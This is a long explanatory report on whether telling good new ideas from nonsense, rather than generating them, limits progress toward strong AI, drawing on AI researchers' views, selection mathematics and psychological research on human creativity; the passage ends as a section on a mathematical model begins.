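# Is telling good new ideas from nonsense the bottleneck for strong AI?

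## The question, the main answers and what would count as evidence

In artificial intelligence, generation means proposing candidate ideas, answers or actions, and checking (also called verification or evaluation) means finding out which candidates are good. A novelist does both, but a chemist may propose a molecule and rely on a laboratory test to show whether it works. The *generator* is the person or program that proposes candidates, and the *checker* is whatever judges them, which may be a computer program, a person, a second AI system or the generator itself.

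Most of the generators in dispute today are language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. Given a piece of text, a language model computes a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Because the choice is random, the same question can produce a thousand different answers, at very little cost. Nothing in this procedure checks a finished answer against the world. Developers first fit the model to a huge body of human writing, then usually train it further by reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model generates answers, and training makes the kinds that earn a reward more likely. The reward may come from human ratings or an automatic test.

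A system that produces new ideas also produces wrong ones. This report calls an output *nonsense* if it is new but wrong or worthless and the system offers it as good. *Strong AI* means a system that can do most intellectual work, including original research, at or above expert human level without a person correcting it. People disagree about whether failure to recognise and repair nonsense is what now keeps these systems from becoming strong AI. The main rival answer is that they don't produce the good ideas in the first place.

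### Three claims that often go together

People who call judgement the bottleneck may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

One claim, that spotting a bad idea is harder than having an idea, is false in general, or at least depends entirely on the task. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei sorts tasks by how the effort of checking an answer compares with the effort of producing it. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but a moment to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Some proposals take far longer to check than to make. Anyone can invent a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it benefits a general population would take years. Wei also points out that tasks can become easier to check. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial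 to check, and good tests make code easy to check.

The bottleneck claim proper is different. It is that today's systems lack the ability to check ideas, so improving checking would help more than improving anything else, whether or not checking is harder than generating ideas. Wei holds that the ease of training an AI on a task is proportional to how checkable the task is, since reinforcement learning needs a judgment of each attempt, preferably one that is fast, cheap and accurate. If he is right, the lack of a checker limits what a system can learn in training as well as its ability to filter its finished answers.

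In *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001), Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, set out the principle that an AI system can create and maintain knowledge only as far as it can verify that knowledge itself. His example of a system that couldn't do this was CYC, a giant hand-built database of common-sense facts, which had no way to check whether birds have wings. As long as people must find the errors, he argued, a system can't grow larger than what people can monitor and understand. The chess computer Deep Blue did better because it tested each move by searching ahead, though it relied on a human-tuned formula for scoring positions. The backgammon program TD-Gammon went further by improving its scoring formula itself.

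In Sutton's 2001 principle, "itself" can mean without people or without any outside information. Sutton objected to dependence on people, so a system that runs its own experiments would satisfy him. Such a system has an *outside checker*, such as an experiment, a program run or proof-checking software, whose result does not depend on the generator's beliefs. The principle does not call for *self-checking*, a much stronger requirement in which a model judges its own output with no outside information.

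One of these claims can be true when another is false. A program that fills in sudokus at random, without using the rules, is held back by its lack of a checker, even though sudokus are easy to check. The bison diet is hard to check, but the remedy is a clinical trial, which introspection can't replace.

### The case for judgement as the bottleneck

In *Terence Tao*, a March 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the mathematician said that AI had driven the cost of generating ideas "down to almost zero", much as the internet did for communication. People can now produce thousands of theories about a single scientific problem, but they can't find out at that scale which ones advance the subject and which are dead ends. Scientists can debate one paper and reach a consensus within a few years, but Tao worried that they couldn't do this for a thousand papers a day. He said many journals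 were already reporting a flood of AI-generated submissions.

His examples from astronomy show that even very good scientists can struggle to tell good ideas from bad ones. Kepler believed for years that the planets' orbits nest inside the five Platonic solids. Tycho Brahe's observations, ten times more precise than any earlier ones, disagreed with the theory by about 10%, and none of Kepler's adjustments quite closed the gap. Kepler's third law, which relates the length of a planet's year to its distance from the Sun, rested on about six data points, as did Johann Bode's later rule for the spacing of the planets. Bode's rule later fit Uranus and Ceres but failed badly for Neptune. The original data gave no way to tell that Kepler's law was real and Bode's rule was a coincidence. Copernicus's model of the planets was also less accurate than Ptolemy's, so a checker that scored theories on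 accuracy would have rejected the better one.

Those stories support the difficulty claim for big scientific theories. In *Increasingly bizarre typos?*, the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving gives checking an equally central role but is far more optimistic about it. He argues that creative thought depends on loose associations between related but different ideas, and that the same looseness produces mistakes at every level, from a skipped word to a mistaken political view held for decades. But he thinks recognising an error in a thought is often much easier than having the thought. He supports this with P ≠ NP, the unproved but widely believed conjecture that some problems have answers that are quick to check but slow to find. The conjecture concerns problems whose answers can be confirmed by a short calculation, which excludes the bison diet. Irving admits that "error" is a fuzzy notion for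 human-style thinking, and that defining it in general would amount to specifying AI formally.

Irving then argues that a thinker's best error rate lies near the boundary between too much error and too little. With too much, a long train of thought decays into noise within a few steps. With almost none, thinking becomes rigid, and the thinker drops interesting ideas before exploring them because they aren't the most interesting ones available. He compares this to the damping in a controller for a heater or a robot, which oscillates with too little, responds slowly with too much, and reacts fastest near a critical value in between. A thinker near the boundary can also go back over the same train of thought under stricter standards, as a mathematician does when turning a hunch into a proof. Irving is optimistic because of theorems about computers with faulty parts, in which a modest amount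 of error correction is nearly as good as an unlimited amount. He expects AI systems to make the stricter second pass whenever a decision matters, and says that people can do this too but don't do it enough.

Irving rejects the claim that detection is generally harder but still treats it as decisive. The weak point is the second pass, which has to actually be stricter than the first. If the loose association that produced a bad idea also makes the idea look right on review, replaying the thought will only confirm it. Irving mentions human mistakes of roughly this kind, which later thinking reinforces rather than corrects.

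Sutton returned to the subject in a talk in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he thinks much of today's generative AI fits an old researchers' joke about a paper that is both novel and good, except that the good parts aren't novel and the novel parts aren't good. A model that has only learned to imitate examples gives good output when it stays near them, because the examples are good. When it leaves them, it does so at random, and on a factual question people call the result a hallucination. Sutton holds that discovery takes variation, evaluation and selective retention, which is how the psychologist Donald Campbell explained human creativity decades earlier. An imitating model supplies the variation, but without evaluation a good novelty that turns up by chance "flickers away and is lost".

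An obvious reply is that few people now use a model like that. Reinforcement learning already tries variants, scores them and keeps what works, and many products run the model inside a program that tests its output. Sutton grants a good deal of this. By "ordinary" generative AI he means models that don't evaluate their own output at the time of use, and he exempts a whole list of systems as capable of true creativity and true discovery:

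- AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which play board games
- AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures
- AlphaProof, which writes formal mathematical proofs
- GT Sophy, which races simulated cars
- Claude Code, in which a language model writes programs, runs them and reads the results

AlphaFold differs from the others on the list because it learned mostly by imitating known structures. The others all receive an external signal of success, such as a won game, a valid proof or a passing test.

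Given those exemptions, the talk mainly describes which part of an AI system is responsible for its success, rather than judging AI as a whole. Some would still object that evaluation during training is different from evaluating a new idea when it appears, and critics of reinforcement learning add that it mostly raises the odds of good answers the model could already give. On the other side, the split between novel and good is too sharp. A model's output can be both random and dependent on learned material, because familiar parts can come together in a combination nobody has written down, and the whole may be both new and good. Imitation alone doesn't provide a way of telling which combinations those are. People also supplied the rules of Go and the standard for a valid proof, so the exempted systems are good evidence that adding a checker helps, but weak evidence that a system can work out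 its own standard of judgement where nobody has supplied one.

A popular forum version of the bottleneck argument starts from price. A model can list a thousand solutions to climate change for very little money; most are bad and a few are probably good; therefore the rate-limiting step is picking the few. Human experts, on this view, acquire the knack over decades of seeing which ideas worked. One enthusiast built a small test. A model proposed three solutions to a problem, picked the most interesting, wrote three variations on it, picked again, and went on like this for ten rounds. No great idea came out. The experimenter suspected the picking, but conceded that the model hadn't proposed anything great either. The concession matters more than it may seem. If five ideas in a thousand are good, thirty independent draws contain at least one good idea only about 14% of the time, so even a perfect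 judge would usually have come away with nothing. (Variations on a theme aren't independent draws, but that could cut either way.)

### The case that the ideas are missing

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, thinks the bottleneck is coming up with new ideas rather than judging them. His March 2025 essay, *The Einstein AI model*, responds to a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would compress a century of discovery into five or ten years. Wolf had been a straight-A student who could predict the exam questions, and he was shocked to find himself a mediocre researcher. If something wasn't in a book, he could come up with it only as a fairly useless variation on a known theory. He thinks language models have the same weakness. They do "manifold filling", by which he means filling the gaps between things people already know, and he thinks that if current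 trends continue we'll get a country of "yes-men on servers".

Wolf thinks such a student lacks the ability to come up with the question. Copernicus went against everything his training data would have told him. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed editing genes with CRISPR, which turned out to be a bacterial immune system, some 25 years after its discovery. Difficult benchmarks don't measure this ability, because they have closed answers that somebody already knows. Wolf doesn't count AlphaGo's famous move 37 either, because it was a brilliant answer to a question already defined by the rules of Go. For him, the Einstein-level feat would have been to invent Go. He was blunter in June, telling Nolan (2025), in *AI is more likely to create a generation of ‘yes-men on servers’*, that asking the question is the hard part of science and that the answer is often obvious after that.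 In October, according to Newsio's *Why current AI models won’t make scientific breakthroughs* (2025), he added as a reason that models predict what is likely, while a scientist is looking for something very unlikely that happens to be true.

*On the Creativity of AI Agents*, by Franceschelli and Musolesi, makes a more academic form of the argument. It starts from the standard definition of creativity, which requires an idea to be both original and effective, and uses the philosopher Margaret Boden's three kinds. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. Exploratory creativity finds new ideas within the existing rules of a field. Transformational creativity changes the rules, so that people can think what they couldn't think before. The paper argues that systems built on language models achieve the first two but not the third, because every step they take, even inventing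 a tool for themselves, comes from a probability model of existing human language. It also concedes that testing for transformation is an open and perhaps unsolvable problem, which makes it hard to refute the claim that these systems lack transformational creativity.

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it would find general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthroughs?", Zhang 2026) describes some similar attempts. The independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it the photoelectric effect and the lift thought experiment that had helped Einstein. Mostly it produced plausible-sounding physics prose that showed no grasp of how the phenomena fit together. Once it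 suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it took the idea no further. A second team tried to exclude everything after 1930 from its model's training text, but found that the model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s because wrongly dated documents had leaked in.

These failures are weak evidence about the best current models, because an independent researcher can't train at the scale of a leading laboratory and far less text survives from before 1900. Another result in Zhang's article is harder to attribute to a lack of material. Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues gave an orbital-mechanics model simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something, but it produced a different incorrect law of gravity for each system.

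Part of Wolf's essay is now out of date. He wrote in March 2025 that language models hadn't produced any new knowledge by connecting previously unrelated facts. In May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mullainathan called this real conceptual progress because the AI had introduced some small new abstractions rather than only searching by brute force. The disproof also outdates Tao's remark two months earlier that he hadn't yet seen AI tools take the next step when every standard technique fails. But Wolf had expected elegant proofs from AI soon and said in advance that they wouldn't count as paradigm shifts. Mullainathan too thinks the disproof drew together ideas already in the literature and was no Einstein-style leap.

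How far Wolf disagrees with the judgement camp depends on what AI lacks. A program can easily print "What if everyone is wrong about this?" after every sentence in every textbook, but the output is worthless because the skill lies in knowing which sentences to question. On this reading, asking great questions is a matter of selection, and the model that wrote about independent pulses of light and moved on showed poor judgement. Zhang comes close to this reading in concluding that AI is still poor at judging which problems deserve stubborn effort. On the stronger reading of Wolf, the decisive concept never appears among the candidates, however many are generated. A better filter would then have nothing good to select, and the bottleneck claim would be wrong.

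### When good ideas are rare

Some arithmetic helps show how good a checker has to be. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 ideas, of which 5 are good, and a checker accepts 90% of the good ones, or 4.5 on average. The proportion of accepted ideas that are good then depends on the checker's *false acceptance rate*, the share of bad ideas it accepts.

| False acceptance rate | Good ideas accepted | Bad ideas accepted | Share of accepted ideas that are good |
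|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 | about 50 | 8% |
| 1% | 4.5 | about 10 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 4.5 | about 1 | 82% |

A checker that correctly rejects 95% of bad ideas still passes about 50 of the 995 bad ones. Because there are only 5 good ideas, more than nine in ten of the ideas it passes are bad. Even if it accepted all 5 good ideas, the share of passed ideas that are good, shown in the top row, would rise only to 9%.

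Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, a study of why drug discovery became so expensive, write the same relation in terms of odds. The ratio of good to bad candidates coming out of a check equals the ratio going in, multiplied by the rate at which the checker accepts good candidates and divided by the rate at which it accepts bad ones. Here the ratio going in is 5 to 995, and the 5% checker improves it 18-fold, which still leaves only about 8% of the accepted ideas good. A second 5% checker would improve the ratio 18-fold again if its mistakes were independent of the first's, raising the share of good ideas to about 62%. If it made the same mistakes as the first, it would accept the same fifty bad ideas and the share would stay at 8%.

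The share of good ideas the generator produces matters as much as the checker. With the 5% checker, a generator could also reach the 82% in the bottom row by producing about 200 good ideas per thousand instead of 5. When good ideas are rare, an ordinary-looking error rate fills the output with bad ones. Fixing this takes either a much stricter checker or a much better generator, so the example doesn't favour judgement in particular.

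### What a better judge is worth

Often there is no line between good and bad, and the job is to keep the best of many candidates. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove a simple formula for this. Suppose that the true quality of an idea and the checker's score for it are jointly normal, which means roughly that both follow bell curves and a straight line with random scatter relates them. Someone generates N ideas and keeps the one with the top score. The expected gain over picking an idea at random is then

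$$\text{gain} = \rho \times \sigma \times m_N$$

where ρ is the correlation between score and quality, σ is the spread (standard deviation) of quality among the ideas, and m_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. The proof takes a few lines. Measure score and quality in standard deviations and split quality into two parts, ρ times the score plus noise that has nothing to do with the score. Picking the top score pushes the score up to m_N on average. It does nothing to the noise, which averages out to zero. Only the fraction ρ of the gain in score is a gain in quality.

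For N = 1,000, m_N is about 3.24, so a judge whose scores correlate 0.5 with quality gains about 1.62 standard deviations. A perfect judge gains 1.63 from only twelve ideas, so the other 988 only make up for the first judge's mistakes.

More ideas help less and less, because m_N grows very slowly. Going from 1,000 ideas to 10,000 raises it only from 3.24 to about 3.85. With a judge whose correlation is 0.5, that brings the gain to 1.93 standard deviations. Keeping 1,000 ideas and raising the correlation to 0.6 brings it to 1.94. Scannell and Bosley found the same pattern in their model of drug screening. Over much of the range they studied, raising the correlation between a laboratory test and the outcome in patients by 0.1 increased the share of correct decisions more than screening ten times as many candidates. When the test was very poor, even several orders of magnitude more candidates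 made almost no difference. Over the 1980s and 1990s, the number of drug-like molecules each chemist could make rose perhaps 800-fold, and the cost of screening them fell about tenfold. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of each new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. Scannell and Bosley hypothesize that this happened partly because the tests got worse at predicting what works in people. That is plausible, but a model that can reproduce the decline in drug research productivity doesn't prove what caused it.

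The three factors multiply, so either variety or judgement can be the limit. If all the ideas are about equally good, σ is close to zero and even a perfect judge adds little. If the judge's scores are unrelated to quality, ρ is zero and its choice is no better than a random pick, however much the ideas vary. Doubling either σ or ρ doubles the gain. But ρ can't exceed 1, so improving a judge already at 0.9 adds little, while improving one at 0.2 could increase the gain up to fivefold. A generator can also get better on average, which raises the quality of the chosen idea even without a judge.

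Reddy M and Karmakar tested the formula and found that it describes the general shape of the problem but predicts actual numbers poorly. In one set of experiments with small computer programs, a learned judge with a correlation of about 0.5 delivered only 32% of a perfect judge's value at 4,096 candidates. Language models judging code did better than the formula predicts. Their correlation was only about 0.12, but they delivered 74% of the perfect judge's value at 32 candidates because they were good at ranking the top ones. The formula also can't describe a judge whose picks get worse as candidates are added. In the simplest experiment, a judge that looked only at surface features picked better programs as the number of candidates grew to about 512, while a judge that ran the programs kept improving beyond that point. The first judge's picks then got steadily worse, because the larger searches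 turned up more programs that looked right to it but weren't.

The strong form of Wolf's objection denies another of the formula's assumptions, that a good enough idea will always turn up if someone draws enough ideas from the generator. This follows from using a bell curve, which has no upper end. If a generator can't express a certain concept at all, its curve does have an upper end, and neither more draws nor better judgement will produce ideas beyond it.

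### Four tests

The most direct test is to improve the checker without changing the generator, for example by running a model's code instead of relying on the model's own assessment of it. If results improve a lot, the generator was already producing good candidates and the old checker was failing to select them. If results barely improve, either the generator wasn't producing good candidates or the old checker was already adequate.

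The opposite test is to keep the checker fixed and improve only the generator. If better or more varied ideas lead to better results, ideas were at least part of the limit. Because the factors multiply, a system can improve in both tests, in which case we should compare how much each change helped and the resources it took. Idea generation and checking are hard to separate in a single language model, since the same network does both and training it changes both. Experiments are much cleaner in systems with a separate outside checker.

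Researchers can also leave the system unchanged and measure how well it would have done with perfect *selection*, the choice of which candidate to keep or submit. They have it produce k answers to each problem and count the share of problems with at least one right answer, which is called *coverage* or pass@k. Suppose coverage is 80% and the system's own picks are right on 50% of the problems. Poor selection then accounts for the 30-point gap, and on the remaining 20% of problems the system produced no right answer. These figures depend on k, and lucky guesses inflate coverage if the answers are short. The test also requires knowing which answers are right, so on open research problems experts or a proof checker must check them first.

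The last kind of evidence is what a system does when it has failed. *Abstention* means declining to answer, or marking a result as partial, instead of giving a wrong answer. Suppose two systems each solve 40 problems out of 100. The first leaves the remaining 60 blank, while the second submits confident but wrong proofs for them. Their coverage may be the same, but a mathematician can use the first system's output as is and has to check every line of the second's. A system can avoid all mistakes by declining every problem, so the test also has to count the right answers it withheld.

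## Human creativity: producing many ideas and choosing among them

Some people produce original work for decades and can tell that most of their ideas are useless. They are the best-studied example of a system that both produces new ideas and judges them, although psychologists have studied how people come up with ideas far more than how they choose among them.

### Blind variation and selective retention

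In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that creative thinking is a kind of trial and error. A person comes up with possible answers to a problem without knowing which will work, tests them, and keeps the ones that pass. Campbell called the first step blind variation and the rest selective retention, and Sutton's account of discovery borrows the scheme. "Blind" means that the thinker doesn't know in advance which ideas will work, so the variations don't have to be random. Dean Keith Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, gives the example of James Watson, who used molecular models to find out how the four bases of DNA pair up inside the double helix. Watson had four combinations to try and knew that one must fit. He could test them systematically, but as far as he knew, each had only a one-in-four chance of working.

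People can test ideas against the outside world, as Thomas Edison did when he tried one lamp filament after another, or in their heads with a thought experiment, which is close to self-checking. Campbell's theory allows both, so we can't infer from it how well people judge ideas without outside help.

Simonton, the theory's most prolific defender, has tried to show that creative ideas have to arise this way. He gives each idea three numbers between 0 and 1. The first, p, is how readily the idea comes to mind, u is how useful it turns out to be, and v is how much the thinker knew beforehand about its usefulness. The idea's creativity is then

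$$c = (1 - p) \times u \times (1 - v)$$

so an idea scores well only if it is original, useful and surprising. With p = 0.1, u = 0.9 and v = 0.5, it scores about 0.41. If the thinker had been nearly sure of it in advance, with v = 0.9, it would score only 0.08. Solving an equation with the quadratic formula scores zero, because anyone who knows the formula knows that it will work. A highly creative idea therefore needs a low v, and someone who doesn't know whether an idea is useful has to test it.

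This conclusion follows from the definition, and Simonton admits that this makes the theory look like a tautology. He answers that the theory predicts two things. People should make many useless attempts on the way to a good one, and the good one could come anywhere in the sequence, so they will sometimes return to an idea they had set aside. Picasso's sketches for *Guernica* show both patterns. Simonton concedes that single cases can't confirm the theory and calls for a large sample of well-documented ones. He says the theory would fail for exceptional creativity if highly creative people usually got their best ideas on the first try.

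Half a century before Campbell, the mathematician Henri Poincaré attributed invention almost entirely to selection. In *L'Invention Mathématique* he wrote that anyone can make new combinations of known mathematical objects, but that there are infinitely many and most are of no interest. Invention, he wrote, "is discernment, choice." He then qualified this in a passage that The Marginalian (2012) reprints. The word "choose" suggests a shopper examining samples one by one, and there are far too many combinations for that. Poincaré thought that the sterile ones never reach the inventor's conscious mind.

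Simonton describes something similar in experts. No chemist today would even consider explaining a reaction by phlogiston, the substance that early chemists thought burning things gave off. He calls this foresight trivial, since avoiding a useless idea isn't creative. But it matters a lot to whether judgement is the bottleneck, because a chemist who never thinks of phlogiston has already done much of the filtering and passes a far better mix of ideas to the next check. Some of what we call having good ideas may therefore be good judgement, applied too early for anyone to notice.

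### Hit rates over a career

Simonton also derived a prediction about whole careers, called the *equal-odds rule*. If creators can't tell which of their works will succeed, each work should have about the same chance, and the number of hits should rise in proportion to the number of attempts. Someone whose works succeed one time in ten can expect 2 hits and 18 misses from 20 works, or 20 hits and 180 misses from 200. The second career looks far more distinguished, even though the success rate is the same.

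Simonton summarises the first evidence, which came from very small samples, in *Abstracts 1-199*. He divided the lives of 10 classical composers into five-year periods and found that they tended to write more major works in the periods when they wrote more music overall. For 10 distinguished psychologists, he compared four accounts of how the ratio of major publications to total publications might change with age, such as rising with expertise or falling as youthful enthusiasm fades, and found that a constant ratio fitted best.

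Much larger data sets support part of the rule. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) found that in film, music and books, any work in a career was equally likely to be the biggest hit. Stanley Kubrick's biggest hit came 30 years after he started. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) found the same random timing for artists' most expensive works, directors' highest-rated films and scientists' most-cited papers. It also found that a person's best few works tend to come close together, which chance alone doesn't explain. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) found another exception. The timing of the most-cited paper was random in every comparison group, but not among faculty whose careers were lined up by the year they got tenure.

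Even if the timing of success is random, some people may be consistently better than others. A model that Roberta Sinatra and colleagues published in 2016 treats the success of each work as luck multiplied by a stable personal factor, and it reproduces the spread of citations in about 2,900 physics careers. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026), which reviews this work, warns against reading the personal factor as ability. A famous name or a rich laboratory could also raise the citations of all of a person's work. People can also succeed without publishing much. Hambrick (1998), summarising Simonton's career model, notes that Gregor Mendel published only eight papers.

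Simonton has since retreated from the rule. He had assumed that if more attempts bring more hits, the ratio of hits to attempts must stay constant, but he now says that later research disproved this link. Forthmann, Szardenings, Dumas and colleagues (2021), in *Strict Equal Odds*, worked out how much creators' hit counts would vary by luck alone if they all had the same hit ratio, which gives a way to test for real differences between people. Forthmann, Weiss and Goecke, in *A cognitive interpretation is not at odds with equal odds*, used data sets of 462 and 331 people to argue that a chance model is compatible with differences in cognitive ability.

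Simonton's other reservation is that the rule isn't a fair test of Campbell's theory, which concerns passing thoughts. A symphony or a paper is what remains after its creator has discarded many thoughts. This makes the career data more relevant to judgement, because the works had already passed their creators' own filter and the biggest success could still come at any point in a career. If people learned from experience to recognise their best work before releasing it, later works should do better. But creators might also take on harder problems as they age, which would hide the improvement. Citations and ratings also measure how others respond, so a fine work may count as a miss. The data exclude ideas that creators rejected in private, so creators could have caught nearly all of their outright nonsense.

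### Choosing among one's own ideas

Researchers can study that private step directly in experiments. Rietzschel (2005), in *From Quantity to Quality*, asked 138 Amsterdam students, in teams of three, to think of ways to improve teaching in their psychology department and then pick the four best ideas. Some teams worked together, while in others the members worked alone and the experimenters pooled their ideas. A trained rater scored every idea from 1 to 5 for originality and for feasibility. One very original idea was to use hypnosis to improve students' concentration.

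*Productivity is not enough* (Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe, 2006) compared teams of students who generated ideas alone with teams who generated them together. Those who worked alone produced 57 ideas per team against 27, and 13 good ideas against 4, where good meant above average in both originality and feasibility. This advantage disappeared when the students chose among their ideas. Their picks were hardly better than the average of what they had produced, and the number of good ideas available had almost no correlation with the originality (0.02) or feasibility (0.09) of the picks. The students were still satisfied with their choices.

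To test whether students needed to be told what to look for, Rietzschel gave 30 of them ideas from the first experiment and told half the students to choose by originality and feasibility. The instruction made no difference. In another experiment, 55 students chose from their own ideas, some after marking the promising ones or crossing out the weak ones. Again, no group chose ideas that were better than the average of those it had produced.

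Asking for originality alone did help. In one experiment 85 students chose four ideas from the same list of 50, and in another 102 students each chose one of their own ideas.

| Task and instruction | Average originality of available ideas | Originality of chosen ideas |
|---|---|---|
| List of 50: choose the best | 2.18 | 1.96 |
| List of 50: choose the most creative | 2.18 | 2.78 |
| Own ideas: go by your experience as a student | 2.19 | 2.12 |
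| Own ideas: go by originality | 2.31 | 2.64 |

Students asked to choose the "best" ideas from the list picked less original ones than a random draw would have. Those asked to choose the most creative ideas did clearly better than chance, but the list ranged from completely unoriginal to very original, so they probably still missed many of the best ideas. They were also less satisfied with their choices than the students who chose the "best" ideas.

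The students could tell which ideas were original. Their average ratings of the 50 ideas agreed closely with those of the trained raters (0.87 for originality, where 1 is perfect agreement), although averaging over dozens of people hides a lot of individual error. But they mostly preferred other qualities, and said that when they looked for the "best" ideas, they chose feasible ones that they would like to see carried out. Stroebe, Nijstad and Rietzschel (2014), in *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, likewise conclude that people prefer feasible ideas to original ones.

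It is hard to call that preference a mistake, because nobody put the ideas into practice and the experiments can't show which would have worked. A student who passes over hypnosis in favour of smaller classes may be showing good judgement. The choices were "no better than chance" only as measured on two rating scales. Other laboratories also got somewhat different results. Rietzschel reports that in an experiment by Vicky Putman and Paul Paulus, people who had generated ideas alone later chose more original ones. Their choices were about 60 to 70% as original as the best set they could have picked. A similar experiment by Corinne Faure found no such benefit.

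In these experiments, people erred mostly by being too cautious. The students accepted few absurd ideas, but they also rejected the unusual ones that made the exercise worth doing. Baer and Zhang, in *Discerning creativity*, see the same drift towards mediocre ideas in groups and recommend a structured procedure for choosing. A stricter checker would make this problem worse by rejecting even more unusual ideas, including the good ones.

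### Loose association, achievement and psychosis

Research on attention gives some support to Irving's suggestion that the same looseness produces both ideas and mistakes. People normally learn to ignore things that have proved irrelevant, which psychologists call *latent inhibition*. To measure it, an experimenter repeats an irrelevant sound or image, then sets a task that depends on it. People with strong latent inhibition are slow to notice that it now matters, because they have learned to ignore it. People with weak latent inhibition tend to be more prone to psychosis.

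Carson, Peterson and Higgins (2003), in *Decreased latent inhibition is associated with increased creative achievement in high-functioning individuals*, combined two studies of young people with high IQs and found that high creative achievers had weaker latent inhibition than low achievers. The correlation was a modest 0.31, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. The researchers tested 182 students, according to Harvard Gazette's *The links between creativity, intelligence, and mental illness* (2003). According to Innovations Report's *Biological basis for creativity linked to mental illness*, students under 21 with unusually high achievement in one field were seven times more likely to have low latent inhibition scores, but this figure concerns the extreme end of a small sample.

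Shelley Carson, the lead researcher, explains the link with what she calls the shared-vulnerability model. Creative people and people prone to psychosis both let in material that others screen out, and other abilities help determine whether the result is creativity or psychosis. These may include intelligence and working memory, the capacity to hold several things in mind and work on them. If she is right, the result depends on what people can do with a strange association once they have it, much as the judgement camp would expect. But working memory could just as well help people build ideas as check them.

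The evidence for these protective abilities is much thinner than the evidence for the link itself. Carson, interviewed by Lambert in *Ideas Rain In*, cited a preliminary, unpublished study in which weak latent inhibition and high working memory together predicted creative achievement. Kaufman (2009), in *Faith in Intuition Is Associated With Decreased Latent Inhibition*, tested high-achieving adolescents and found weaker latent inhibition in those who trusted their feelings when making decisions. That finding is consistent with the idea of protective abilities, but it doesn't replicate the result on creative achievement. A study of successful students also can't show what keeps weak latent inhibition from leading to illness. Researchers would have to follow people with equally weak latent inhibition and compare those who fell ill with those who didn't.

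The link also seems to vary by field. Simonton reports that creative artists tend to be less conscientious than average, and creative scientists more conscientious. Future physical scientists usually have conventional upbringings and very rarely show early signs of mental illness, while unusual backgrounds and early signs of illness are more common among artists. He attributes these differences to how much people in a field agree on what counts as good work. Physicists have a fair idea of how colleagues will judge their work, and poets have much less of one. Where standards are clear, creative people may need less looseness, or the field may reject those who have too much of it.

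### Delaying criticism

Irving's remedy for loose thinking was a second, stricter pass. In *Is there a tension between creativity and accuracy?*, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen proposes something similar, but with a much longer delay. New ideas are usually wrong in many ways, even when they contain something important, so he builds a "creative cocoon" of stories around a promising one. These protect the idea from other people and from his own doubts, perhaps for years, until he can find out whether there is anything in it. The stories don't need to be sound as long as the finished work is, and Nielsen thinks someone can hold very high standards for the details while relying on woolly arguments to keep going.

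His main example is Richard Feynman, who told himself that his rivals in the theory of electrons and light were on the wrong track. Feynman eventually gave up his original idea, that an electron doesn't act on itself, and adopted some of theirs, but his hard work on it had led him to something of value. He was good at catching his own errors in the details. Joseph Weber, the pioneer of gravitational-wave detection, is a harder case. He fooled himself for decades about how his detectors worked. Yet leaders of LIGO, the project that finally detected the waves, credit him as a major stimulus.

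Julia Galef, whose scepticism prompted the essay, objects that overconfidence generally stifles experiment, because most people dismiss odd ideas when they trust conventional ones too much. She suggests committing fully to an idea for a while *as if* one were certain of it. Nielsen replies that Feynman and Weber were doing an extreme version of this, though Weber apparently never stopped. The examples also suffer from a selection effect, since we remember Weber because others succeeded where he failed, while people who clung to a wrong idea and inspired no one are forgotten.

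Brainstorming has a rule much like Nielsen's. Its inventor, the advertising executive Alex Osborn, told people not to criticise any ideas while producing them, and several experiments that Rietzschel reviews found that people have more or better ideas when they don't expect judgement. His own first experiment suggests that having an audience matters. He told some teams to treat generating and choosing ideas as two separate tasks, and others to treat them as one. Groups talking face to face produced 1.34 ideas a minute with separate tasks and 0.78 with a single task. People working alone did no worse with the single task, and possibly a little better (2.20 a minute against 1.79). But every team that was free to mix the two activities produced its ideas first and chose afterwards, so the experiment didn't test the effect of mixing them.

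### Filtering by other people

Neither Feynman nor Weber had to be his own final judge. Weber's contemporaries concluded that his detectors didn't work, whatever he believed. One reader of Nielsen's essay suggested that collaboration helps because one person can daydream while the other checks the ideas rigorously. Another thought that the conflict between creativity and accuracy should fade wherever checking is easy, as in programming, where people can run the code instead of relying on their own doubt.

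Simonton notes that Campbell's theory covers only the creator's decision about which ideas are worth sharing. A whole community then judges those ideas, using its own methods and making its own mistakes. Experts at first refused to believe what Galileo saw through his telescope and Leeuwenhoek through his microscope. Those errors took time to correct, but the two men didn't have to convince everyone at once, and later observers could look for themselves.

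Much of what looks like a great scientist's good judgement may therefore come from colleagues, rivals, instruments and the forgetting of bad ideas over decades. This makes the lone human creator a poor standard for an AI, because even eminent people may not be able to sort their own new ideas reliably without outside help. A research community is a fairer comparison, though it sorts ideas far more slowly than any of its members as well as much better.

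## A mathematical model: avoiding nonsense without losing breadth

A human researcher has colleagues and instruments to catch mistakes. Theoretical computer scientists have studied a generator without such help, which receives examples of good output but no feedback on which of its own attempts were bad.

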